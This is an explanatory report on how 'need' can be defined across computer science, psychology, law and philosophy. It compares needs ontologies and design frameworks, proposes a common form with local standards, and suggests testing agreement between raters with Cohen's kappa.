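Mistakes are likely when an organisation uses a legal need in place of a software requirement, or the reverse. Suppose an English council buys a tablet for a depressed man who has an eligible need because he cannot keep up his relationships or cook for himself. The supplier's requirement is that users can ring a relative within three taps, and the tablet meets it. If the man has nobody to ring, the council has still not met his need for relationships.

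## Attempts at a definition several disciplines can use

A council and a software supplier can each use the word "need" correctly and still leave a depressed man with a tablet and nobody to call. Human and Watkins hope to prevent such failures through working agreements on common definitions that people could apply as easily in computer science as in psychology, law or social work. But they expect definitions to vary by context, so a health care AI might use one variant and a criminal justice system another. They do not think a single universal definition is required, and they doubt it is even desirable.

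Human and Watkins give several reasons for this: any concept is hard to define in ordinary language, people use "need" both casually and professionally, and needs themselves are complex. They compare the word with "intelligence", which everyone seems to understand until they have to define it. They want to allow several approaches without treating them all as equally valid. But they do not specify what should stay the same when the definition changes from a hospital to a prison.

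### Software vocabularies for needs

In computing, an ontology formally describes the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate, so that software can reason about them. In *Ontology for Representing Human Needs* (2017), Human, Fahrenbach, Kragulj and colleagues proposed OpeNeeD, a family of ontologies for data about needs. They used it to record, enrich and search the results of a needs assessment in one district of Vienna. They hoped it would also let people publish citizens' needs as linked data, a web format that lets software combine information from different sources.

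OpeNeeD was a proof of concept, and there is little sign that others have built on it. Watkins and Human cite it in their editorial. But Biccheri and Ferrario's *An Analysis of the Notion of Need* (2019) reviewed earlier ontologies for services based on needs and did not mention it. A later Canadian project for social workers did not cite it either.

Of the three ontologies that Biccheri and Ferrario reviewed, one used a theory from marketing, another used Maslow's theory, and *Cloud-based Ontology Solution for Conceptualizing Human Needs*, a University of Ottawa thesis, used Max-Neef's. Biccheri and Ferrario complain that all three took the concept of need for granted.

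Gajderowicz, Fox and Grüninger (2018) began their Maslow-based ontology with requests from participants in a Housing First programme, which gives homeless people a home without first requiring them to accept treatment. They found 57 types of goal and linked each to one or more of Maslow's needs. They also distinguished the order in which clients rank their needs from the order that services impose. For example, a man may care most about seeing his children but have to get an identity card first. This distinction would be useful under any theory of needs, but a social worker who preferred Max-Neef's list would have to link all 57 types of goal to that list instead.

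### Thirteen needs for designers

In *Beyond Maslow's Pyramid*, Desmet and Fokkinga (2020) took their definition of a need from Deci and Ryan and concentrated on giving designers a longer list. They name thirteen fundamental needs: autonomy, beauty, comfort, community, competence, fitness, impact, morality, purpose, recognition, relatedness, security and stimulation. Each has four sub-needs, which are illustrative and not necessarily universal. Financial security, for example, matters to many people but not to everyone.

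They chose the thirteen using five criteria from the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary. A fundamental need must:

- apply to everyone, whatever their culture
- not derive from another need
- lead to well-being when people meet it, and to illness or disturbed behaviour when they do not
- motivate people in many different situations
- affect many kinds of behaviour

Desmet and Fokkinga then read six existing lists, coded the needs they found, merged those that overlapped, and argued over the rest until they agreed. Two of the six were lists of human values and one was a list of goals, so they had to assume these could count as needs. All six lists include something like autonomy, but only two include beauty. Their third criterion requires that going without a need makes people ill, and they offer no separate evidence that this is true of beauty. Because they worked by consensus, we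 also don't know whether two other researchers would have arrived at the same thirteen needs.

Their questionnaires instead tested how well pictures and products convey the needs. In one, 72 people rated how well each of 130 images represented a need. In another, 34 people looked at alarm clock designs and divided ten points among the thirteen needs for each design. The researchers highlighted any need that averaged at least 1 point. This was a low bar, because dividing the points evenly would give each need about 0.77. The averages also do not show whether people agreed. An average of 2 could mean that everyone gave 2 points, or that half gave 4 and the rest gave none.

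The list does seem to help designers notice when a product harms a need. One student, Eva Dijkhuis, studied children's wheelchairs and found that conventional models harmed the need for autonomy. Their prominent push handles suggested that the child had to be pushed around, so Dijkhuis designed a wheelchair that didn't give that impression. Desmet and Fokkinga report nearly ten years of use in student and commercial projects, including work on elderly care and air travel. Huang and Desmet have since divided each need into two facets to give designers a more precise shared vocabulary. But the list does not specify how much comfort or security is enough, so a council could not use it to decide who qualifies for care.

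### Fixing the amount in advance

Researchers on distributive justice have worked across more disciplines. The economist Stefan Traub in Hamburg and the social scientist Bernhard Kittel in Vienna led a group of philosophers, psychologists, economists, sociologists and political scientists studying need-based justice. The German Research Foundation began funding the group in 2015, and in 2020 Traub and Kittel edited a book of its work, *Need-Based Distributive Justice*.

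In one of the group's studies, German adults divided firewood between two hypothetical people who differed either in how much wood they needed to keep warm or in how much they had chopped. Participants gave the needier person a larger share than that person had contributed, but gave less to people who were to blame for their own disadvantage.

The researchers had decided in advance how much wood each person needed, and in some of the group's laboratory experiments they also set the need themselves, as a threshold. This is a sensible way for a philosopher and an economist to work on the same data, because both can compare the amount required with the amount received. They can also leave open why that amount of warmth is a need, which a housing department would have to decide.

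### Three kinds of agreement

These projects suggest that people from different disciplines could agree on one definition, on translations between separate definitions, or on a shared template that each discipline fills in.

A single definition of need either excludes some established uses of the word or does little to explain why needs matter. Most doctors and philosophers could accept that a need is whatever a person must have to avoid serious harm. But engineers would then have to find another term for user needs, such as a presenter's need for a clock, since overrunning by five minutes does the presenter no serious harm. Defining a need as whatever is necessary for some end would include the clock, but also an arsonist's match.

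Biccheri, Ferrario and Porello, in *Needs and Intentionality* (2020), keep separate definitions and state how they are related. They distinguish four senses of "need" in formal logic:

- need₀: a mental state of needing something
- need₁: an instrumental goal, where getting the thing is enough to achieve a further goal
- need₂: an instrumental goal where the thing is enough and nothing else would do
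- need₃: a goal that a person has for its own sake, such as food, and whose absence causes harm

Under these translations, anyone who has a need₂ also has a need₁, and anyone who has a need₃ also has a need₀. But neither need₁ nor need₂ implies need₀, because people can pursue a goal they merely desire.

In their example, Maria is a single woman on a low income who has just had a baby. If a child allowance is the only way she can afford what the baby requires, she has a need₂ for it. If her local administration could also deliver food and lend her clothes and nappies, the allowance is a need₁ instead. Whether she needs the allowance in the stronger sense therefore depends on the services available where she lives, and an official who received her file from another town would have to check them before copying the entry.

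The four senses leave gaps. A commuter needs petrol to drive to work, but petrol is not enough without a car, so this ordinary need fits neither need₁ nor need₂. The rule for need₃ covers what follows from having such a need but not when someone has one, so a doctor who knows that a patient will come to harm cannot use it to conclude that the patient has a need₃. The rule also requires a mental state, which makes it hard to apply to someone in a coma. Biccheri and Ferrario had earlier pointed out that people in a coma need treatments they are not aware of.

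Even so, *Needs-driven OWL Ontology for Public services*, from the Italian research institute ISTC-CNR, builds the distinction between senses into a tool for people who design services. Translating definitions directly into one another may work well for a few, but the number of translations grows quickly. Ten definitions would require 90 one-way translations, nine for each. With a common form, they would require only 20, one into the form and one out of it for each definition.

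Rosu, Fox and Gajderowicz (2022), in *Compass Needs Ontology*, built such a form for social workers in Canada. A social worker records the client's current state and desired state. The difference between them is a problem, which leads to a goal and then to a need. The need consists of an action and something measurable, such as "improve" and "English". The form also covers satisfiers, how long a state is likely to last, and whether the need is normative, expressed or both.

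Local values fit into this form easily. "Is of age" means being 18 in Ontario and 19 in British Columbia. Immigration status is more complicated, because the federal ministry has its own categories and local agencies use others, such as "refugee claimant". A record can hold codes from several organisations and show which organisation maintains each one, so an agency can share a file without giving up its own terms.

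This project is further into practical use than OpeNeeD apparently is. Rosu, Gajderowicz and Fox (2023), in *Representing Goals, Needs and Outcomes in Social Work*, extended the form to communities and organisations, which Human and Watkins also want a definition to cover. They report that a platform for social services and a module for managing refugee programmes both include it.

However, the form favors some theories of need over others. Rosu and colleagues make every need depend on a goal and do not distinguish needs from desires. Wiggins would object that a diabetic needs insulin whether or not anyone has set a goal. A social worker could still record the insulin as a normative need, but only after attaching it to a goal.

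The table compares the three kinds of agreement.

| | One definition | Separate definitions with translations | Common form with local values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | The definition and its standard | Rules about which senses imply which | The questions to answer about each need |
| What can vary | The satisfiers | Each discipline's definition | The answers, including the standard |
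| Closest attempt | Desmet and Fokkinga's list | Biccheri and colleagues | Rosu and colleagues |
| Main difficulty | It excludes established uses or becomes vague | Each new definition requires many translations | People may overlook that their standards differ |

A common form seems the most promising of the three for AI. It suits what Human and Watkins want, because the questions can stay the same while the answers differ between a hospital and a prison. It also rests on something philosophers mostly accept. Biccheri and Ferrario note that those who think all needs are instrumental and those who think some are absolute agree that needs exist, come in different types and differ from their satisfiers.

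### One form in four disciplines

The next table is this report's own synthesis. It combines a gap account of needs with a universal account, and adds questions about satisfiers, time and who decides.

| Question | Computer science | Psychology | Law | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose need is it? | A presenter's | A new employee's | A disabled woman's, in England | A type 1 diabetic's |
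| What is the standard? | Finishing the talk on time | Psychological well-being | Managing daily life without a significant effect on well-being | Avoiding serious harm |
| What does it require? | Knowing how much time is left | Feeling close to others and mattering to them | Washing and dressing without help, pain, danger or long delays | A safe level of blood sugar |
| What is the present state? | She cannot see a clock | Her colleagues ignore her | She needs help with both | Safe, while his insulin lasts |
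| What would meet the need? | A clock on the screen, or a colleague with a card | Colleagues who include her | A care worker, or perhaps an adapted bathroom and clothes | Insulin, with no substitute |
| Who decides? | The design team | A psychologist, from her answers | The minister set the standard, and the council applies it | Nobody sets the standard, but his doctor judges what he requires |
| When does it apply? | During the talk | Over the coming months | Until the council next reviews her care | For the rest of his life |

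The diabetic's need appears even though he has no shortfall at present, and planners who follow Kaufman or Scriven could both use his entry.

The question "Who decides?" covers both where a standard comes from and who applies it. In law, one body sets the standard and another judges whether a person falls below it. On Wiggins's view, nobody sets the standard for what a diabetic needs. A better form would therefore have a separate box for each question.

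The table also suggests that a definition can vary by context, so a hospital and a prison can use different standards, levels and judges as long as they record them and mean the same thing by each question. Suppose a prison records a criminogenic need by writing that a man "needs" to stop seeing his friends. If the file goes to a clinic without the standard, a nurse may think his friends are making him ill. To prevent this mistake, the prison has to record that its standard is a lower risk of reoffending, but it doesn't have to adopt the clinic's definition.

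Open-ended needs such as self-actualisation fit the form only as aims. Preferences fit fairly well, because someone who thinks a chatbot should do whatever an informed user would choose can enter that as the standard, just as the widower's doctor enters good health.

### Moral disagreement in the standard box

A critic could object that the form leaves the moral argument unresolved. "Avoiding serious harm" and "fewer burglaries" would both appear under "standard", as if they were the same kind of thing. Staff might assume from a completed form that somebody had already settled what the prison owes the prisoner.

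A defender could reply that people disagreed before anyone designed a form, and that the word "need" had hidden their disagreement. If the burglar's file lists treatment for panic attacks under "his health" and new friends under "public safety", the manager can see that the two entries serve different purposes. The prisoner can also object to the standard itself, which is hard to do if he doesn't know what it is.

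The defender seems right, as long as people can see the standard when they make decisions. A score could easily hide it. In Rosu and colleagues' system, social workers give each need an acuity score, which may reflect intensity, importance or urgency, depending on the context. Some services accept only clients with high scores. If the prison rated both of the burglar's needs "high", they would rank equally on a list sorted by score, and nobody reading the list would know why either mattered. It would be safer to rank needs only against others with the same standard, and to have a named person choose between standards and give reasons.

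Recording disagreement is also harder than the defender suggests. Rosu and colleagues describe a client who wants to remain without housing but whose social worker has set a goal of residential treatment for addiction. They leave the question of how to represent such conflicts to future work. Until then, an agency would have to keep two records for the client or let one person's goal replace the other's.

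Whoever fills in the standard also gains power. Watkins and Human point out that defining needs can determine who gets resources, and that an AI system that decides what a patient needs has much more power than one that only offers options. A chatbot could reasonably suggest entries for the widower's sleep or meals, but it should not choose the standard for judging them.

### Testing whether people can share a definition

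Rosu and colleagues checked that software using their ontology could answer questions such as "What are the unmet needs of client X?" They also had experts review the ontology's terms and used an automated reasoner to look for contradictions. But the ontology could pass all three tests even if two social workers recorded different needs for the same client.

Researchers could get better evidence by having social workers, psychologists, lawyers and software engineers assess the same hundred case files. Half of each group would use the common form, and the rest would describe the clients' needs in their usual way. If the form helps, people from different fields should agree more often when they use it, ideally almost as often as colleagues in the same field do.

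Simple percentages would exaggerate the agreement. Suppose a lawyer and a psychologist each say that 80 of the 100 clients need support, and they give the same answer in 74 cases. If they had picked their 80 clients at random, we would expect them to agree in 68 cases, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be

κ = (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

So they would have achieved only about a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

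Researchers should calculate the figure separately for each question on the form. People from different fields should be able to agree on how many hours a client sleeps. They may choose different standards, but each should be able to identify the standard another person used. This is the form's main purpose, so the form has failed if the lawyer reads the psychologist's copy and cannot tell whether the aim was health or public safety.

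Another test would be whether someone else can use a completed form. A hospital social worker could fill one in for a patient who is going home, and a council assessor who has never met the patient could use it to predict which kinds of help the social worker would accept as meeting the need. If the assessor predicts incontinence pads and the social worker would accept only help to reach the toilet, the form did not convey something important about the need.

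High agreement would still not prove that the raters were right, since people from four professions can share a mistaken idea of what widowers need. Researchers would also have to check how the clients were doing some months later and ask them what the forms had left out.
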